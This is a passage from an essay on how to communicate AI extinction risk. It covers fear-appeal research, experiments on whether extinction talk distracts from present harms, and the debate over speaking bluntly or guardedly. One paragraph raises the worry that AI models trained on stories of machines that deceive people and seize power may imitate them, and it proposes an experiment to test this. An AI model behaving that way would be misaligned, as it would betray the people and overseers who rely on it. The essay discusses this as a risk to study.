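Psychologists have studied fear appeals for decades, mostly in connection with health. A fear appeal describes a danger and recommends some action to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Those who received the more frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on attitudes, intentions or behaviour in line with its recommendation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

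The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. On average, frightening messages without this assurance did not backfire, although some theories predict that they will because people who are offered no way out will control their fear by denying the danger. Individual studies varied. In one by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had practically no effect without the assurance and an effect of 0.81 with it.

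*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), an analysis of 19,736 people, found that fear appeals worked better when they included assurance that the recommended action was effective. Assuring people that they were capable of taking the action made no detectable difference. This is a problem for anyone warning of extinction, because nobody can promise that a letter to a politician will prevent an AI catastrophe in the way that a doctor can truthfully say a vaccine prevents tetanus.

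Tannenbaum and colleagues also examined the 89 samples in which the message explicitly mentioned death, and found no support for the predictions they drew from terror management theory. But one comparison slightly supports the case for restraint. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message, although the two groups of messages covered different subjects and their margins of error overlap slightly. Both effects were positive, so these results don't suggest that mentioning death makes a message counterproductive.

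None of this settles whether frightening messages cause distress. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as successful if people moved towards its recommendation, but someone can book a cancer screening and still lie awake worrying. Only 71 of the samples measured fear, and in those the messages raised it by one standard deviation.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Another objection is that dramatic stories about the future draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

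In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the increase was 0.25 points. On average, then, the headlines did not lead people to deny the risk. They also did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than existential ones.

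One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment.

These experiments measured what members of the public thought shortly after reading headlines. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments do not show whether talk of extinction affects funding or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at the wider debate and found little support for the claim that such talk distracts from immediate concerns, because attention to those concerns had not fallen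 and had sometimes grown alongside discussion of extinction.

### Keeping the facts the same

To show an evocation hazard, an experimenter must keep the facts the same and change only their presentation. Hoes and Gilardi instead had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the same *New York Times* style, so that any difference between the groups would come from the content.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study of 100 people, 20 of them friends and family. Each person read one of four texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story about a gradual loss of control. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned. The story produced the largest average increase in concern, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Even a significant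 difference would have been hard to attribute to the story's vividness, because the four texts also made different arguments.

| Research | What differed between the messages | Does it isolate presentation? |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Mainly the topic | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | The topic, in a uniform style | No |
| Wilson | The argument and its form | No |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues, high against moderate fear | How frightening the message was | Partly |

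The comparison in the last row comes from 21 samples that used at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones, with a difference of −0.05 standard deviations. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that extra fear stops helping past some point but does no damage. However, the margin of error runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could have done moderate harm or moderate good. A more frightening message may also contain grimmer facts, not just more lurid wording.

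A better experiment would give all participants the same facts about AI risk, including how a catastrophe might happen and how likely experts think it is. Half would read these facts in a dry report and half in a vivid story. Half of each group would also read about something they could do and the evidence that it might help, which would be the same in both versions. The report would have to list every event in the story, and both versions would have to label those events as invented. Otherwise, readers of the story would have more information, or could mistake the invented events for a forecast.

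The experimenters would measure distress, fatalism and each reader's estimate of the risk, immediately and again a month later. They could offer further reading to see who avoided the subject, and a real petition to see who acted. To detect a difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups, they would need about 1,570 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 6,300 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. If the story left readers more distressed or fatalistic than the report did, and no better informed, it would be an evocation hazard. Another group could read the dry report with a picture of a killer robot, to test whether the image alone makes people dismiss the danger.

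### Violence and imitation

Violence is far too rare for an experiment of this size to measure an effect on it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues list sympathy for violent action among the signs of an AI panic. They quote a 2023 essay in *Time* in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing that states enforce an international ban, not that individuals attack anyone. A flat paraphrase of his proposal would be just as violent, so if it did inspire an attack, the cause would be its content more than its style.

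Vivid rhetoric is to blame for an attack only if the attacker encountered it before planning the attack, was influenced by it, and would probably not have acted after reading the same claims in plain language. Messages or court testimony might establish the first two conditions, but a single case can hardly establish the third. Someone who sincerely believes that a company is about to kill everyone may think violence is justified, however calmly he came to believe it. Similar problems arise when someone blames a breakdown on a vivid account of extinction, because a plain statement of the risk might have been enough to cause it.

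Another worry is that writing about dangerous AI could influence AI systems themselves. Companies train language models on large amounts of text, including stories and research papers about machines that deceive people and seize power. A model might learn that this is how an AI behaves and imitate it. This is closer to Bostrom's template hazard, in which the harm comes from an example that others copy. A dry technical report could supply the example just as well as a thriller, and the worry doesn't depend on whether the system has mental states for the writing to evoke. Style might still matter if, for instance, a system imitated stories in an AI's own voice more readily than reports about one. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same system on plain versions of the same scenarios, vivid versions, or neither, and comparing how the copies behave.

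## Whether to speak bluntly or guardedly about AI risk

Someone deciding how openly to talk about AI risk needs to know what raising the subject suggests about her today, which may differ from what it suggested in 2009. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, tried to change how raising it comes across by publishing the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the group acknowledged that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to make this easier and to show worried experts how many others shared their concerns.

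*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement about the danger. The organisers showed the sentence to a few eminent experts, including Hinton, before it reached employees at the big AI companies. Hendrycks left out policy proposals because a long list "dilutes the message". Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists had signed a letter demanding a six-month pause in training the largest models, but few of them worked at the leading companies. The later statement warned bluntly of the danger but proposed no remedy, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about a pause.

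The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* that they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of views people can hold in public without seeming extreme. By that November, Bostrom was struck by how far opinion had moved, but he told Florence Read of UnHerd that this was mainly due to technical progress, since people had seen for themselves how much better each version of GPT was than the last. The statement and the progress came so close together that nobody can say how much each changed opinion.

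### Who speaks now, and at what cost

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also considered the current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

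In November Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (quoted in Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A week later he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

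Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Quitting early would have cost him those shares even if he had said nothing, but what he said did bring personal attacks. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) writes that people spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus defended him on these points but thought his forecast absurd.

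Nobody in these three cases seems to have lost professional standing the way Bostrom's scholar does. But Christiano was already eminent, Hubinger's job is to study the danger, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry. A junior academic looking for a permanent post would learn little from them about her own prospects. People who stayed quiet out of fear also don't appear in the news.

### The case for bluntness

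Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks that people who fear AI often cause others to disbelieve them. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he argues that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of her belief teaches them to treat it as shameful. If she treats it as a serious concern that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies share, they are more likely to take it seriously too. Soares doesn't use Bostrom's terms, but if he is right, a speaker's embarrassment can create part of the signaling hazard she fears.

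Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start wiping out humanity in as little as three years.

Soares was also surprised by how warmly early readers received his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. He acknowledges that famous strangers seldom answered, and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

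These anecdotes show that some influential people were more worried than their advisers assumed, but not how common such people are. An official who accepts an invitation to dine with people who worry about AI is probably not typical, and a reader who hated the book could politely claim to be busy. Soares also reports that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had endorsed it in public, which suggests that politicians, at least, still thought in 2025 that speaking openly could hurt them.

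The failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill, shows how hard it is to learn from experience whether to speak bluntly about AI risk. The bill would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and it was vetoed. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that the bill had been too mild, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports, and politicians could sense the mismatch. He concedes that the episode fits both views. His friend was later surprised by the endorsements of the book, but pointed out that bluntness could work in 2025 and still have failed in 2023.

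### Reasons to hold back

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, worried in 2023 that the campaign to raise the alarm about AI had succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, the politicians and scientists who had staked their reputations on the danger might look silly by 2028, and they would be harder to persuade a second time, just as the real danger was approaching. He did not think raising the alarm had been wrong, but he wanted people to say clearly that nobody knew when such systems would arrive and that it could well take more than a decade.

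One reader objected that even slow progress would produce AI impressive enough by 2033 that few people would accuse those who had warned about AI risk of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this plausible to likely. Another reader thought that impressive systems would count against those who had given warnings if the systems also seemed useful and harmless. So far, events have favored the first reader's view. Constantin reports that Christiano, explaining his alarm, pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. But Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing what would happen if progress were slow, and progress has since been fast, so that argument remains untested.

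Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar loss of credibility in *The Lemoine Effect*, named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's language models was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises the first alarm about AI, and does so too early, so others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to justify the alarm, people have learned to ignore it.

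Two of the bluntest speakers in the field make this argument, even though it seems to favor keeping quiet. It is compatible with speaking bluntly, because cautious people who hold back can't prevent the early alarm and only leave it to someone less careful. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude instead that governments should act on ordinary warnings rather than wait for an incident so shocking that everyone agrees. Their account is a conjecture built mainly on one case, and events since then count somewhat against it. Many people dismissed warnings of extinction in 2023, but Coxon's post on the same subject later drew more than 115 million views, according to Mills.

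In the Read interview, Bostrom said he had started "slightly worrying" about the opposite excess, that fear of AI might overshoot and lead to a permanent ban. He thought this would be tragic, partly because advanced AI could help protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases. He imagined that a ban could come about if, for example, AI became so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it. That stigma would be a signaling hazard for optimists, although he didn't call it one.

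He also said that overshooting was unlikely, and that the best level of concern was "slightly greater than what we currently have". Many people missed this part. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* presented the interview as a reversal, though it mentioned further down that he still thought concern too low. The story came from an exchange that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* transcribes more fully. Read asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, and he answered "Yeah", explaining that after decades of neglect there was less need to add to the concern. He then repeated that there should be somewhat more of it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that overreaction was a real possibility but much less likely than underreaction. The episode also shows that headlines may leave out a guarded speaker's qualifications.

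### When a warning sounds like an advertisement

In 2023 the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing". Warnings that AI is powerful enough to end humanity imply that the people who build it are doing important work and that any business that ignores it will fall behind. Calo accepted that most of those who had signed the extinction statement were sincere. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that frightening lawmakers can help large companies burden their competitors with regulation, and that a company can present itself as a saviour by promising that its own products will be safe. But he conceded that an individual's motives are hard to guess.

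Warnings about AI in 2026 again drew the charge that they were marketing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interpreted insiders' warnings as claims that their own work was supremely important and needed unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Fortune, 2026) argued that extinction warnings can advertise a technology's extraordinary power.

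In Bostrom's original hazard, a scholar loses standing because her topic makes her look like a crank, so too few able people take it up. A company that warns about its own product may instead gain standing, because the warning makes the product look powerful, and it then has a reason to warn too much. Listeners who suspect this will discount what its employees say. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not it believed in the danger, the warning is no evidence of danger. A sincere employee therefore still loses credibility, but because people think she is promoting the product. An academic with no stake in any AI company largely avoids that suspicion, though she may still look like a crank.

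Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. He adds that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Both points are good evidence that the industry did not invent the danger to sell its products, though the survey may overrepresent worried researchers, as Dietterich's refusal to answer an earlier one suggests.

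They are weaker against Calo, who never denied that the fear was sincere, because a sincere warning can still help to sell a product. Listeners can learn more from warnings that go against the interests of the speaker or the company. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, and Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan is unlikely to reassure customers. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His sacrifice is good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't make his forecast any more accurate.

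### What the disagreement turns on

Bluntness is riskier if listeners punish the belief itself than if they punish the way a speaker expresses it. Soares accepts that arrogance and overconfidence cause a backlash, and says that by courage he means stating the real worry, whatever the tone. A commenter on his essay agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but warned against treating a claim as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid.

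Reactions to Hubinger show how hard it is to separate objections to how a warning is phrased from objections to the warning itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that people hear "10%" from a head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions. Gold's objection is to the phrasing, and Hubinger had partly addressed it by writing that this was what he personally thought. Leaving out the number would also have a drawback, since the *Crying wolf* experiments found that warners kept more trust after a false alarm if they had given a probability. Other critics would object to any talk of extinction, however Hubinger phrased it.

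People also disagree about how much credibility someone loses by warning early. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a warner's estimates are sound and that the disaster she warns of is impossible. If a decade passes without a disaster, Bayes' rule implies that the listener's confidence in her should fall as follows.

| Chance of disaster she gave for the decade | Confidence in her at the start | Confidence after a quiet decade |
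|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |

Someone who gives disaster a 10 percent chance should lose almost no credibility if the decade passes quietly, because she expected that outcome, while someone who is nearly certain of disaster risks most of her credibility. Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear is justified if people remember that experts predicted extinction but forget the odds they gave, and the coverage of Bostrom's interview suggests that this will sometimes happen. People who warn about AI risk can protect themselves by repeating their odds.

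A softened message may also mislead. Soares gives the example of a speaker who fears superintelligence but says only that "we can all agree" it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons. Her statement is true, but her listeners will assume it describes her main worry. In another of his examples, a speaker thinks the danger is substantial but argues that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. This understates her view. It is also a weaker argument, because many people have learned to distrust appeals to tiny chances of enormous harm.

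Softening a warning about AI doesn't always mislead people. A campaigner who cares about both jobs and extinction can give a speech about jobs without deceiving anyone, as long as she doesn't imply that jobs are her only concern. The risk of misleading someone grows when she advises a politician, who may choose a different policy if he knows what she actually expects. Even sceptics can find it useful to know what others expect. Marcus, for example, rejected Coxon's forecast but welcomed his post because it showed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking.

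### A calm tone is not concealment

Much of the case against blunt warnings applies only to lurid ones, and a speaker can drop the lurid language without hiding anything. Soares suggests telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree, stating the belief plainly, offering to explain the reasons, and working with him in the meantime where their interests overlap. Coxon told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly" in the same interview in which he talked about human extinction. In his first Toronto lecture, Christiano used a vivid comparison that made his claim more precise. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by explaining that a takeover meant AI systems would be in charge, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the American military.

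Someone can also conceal her beliefs while sounding alarmed, for instance by giving a terrifying speech about terrorists to avoid mentioning superintelligence. She can spare her listeners distress by choosing plain words and not describing a family dying, but if she leaves out her belief that the family might die, she weakens the norm of truthful reporting that Bostrom thought might be fragile. She doesn't have to volunteer an estimate of the risk every time, and if someone asks for one, she can say she would rather not give it.
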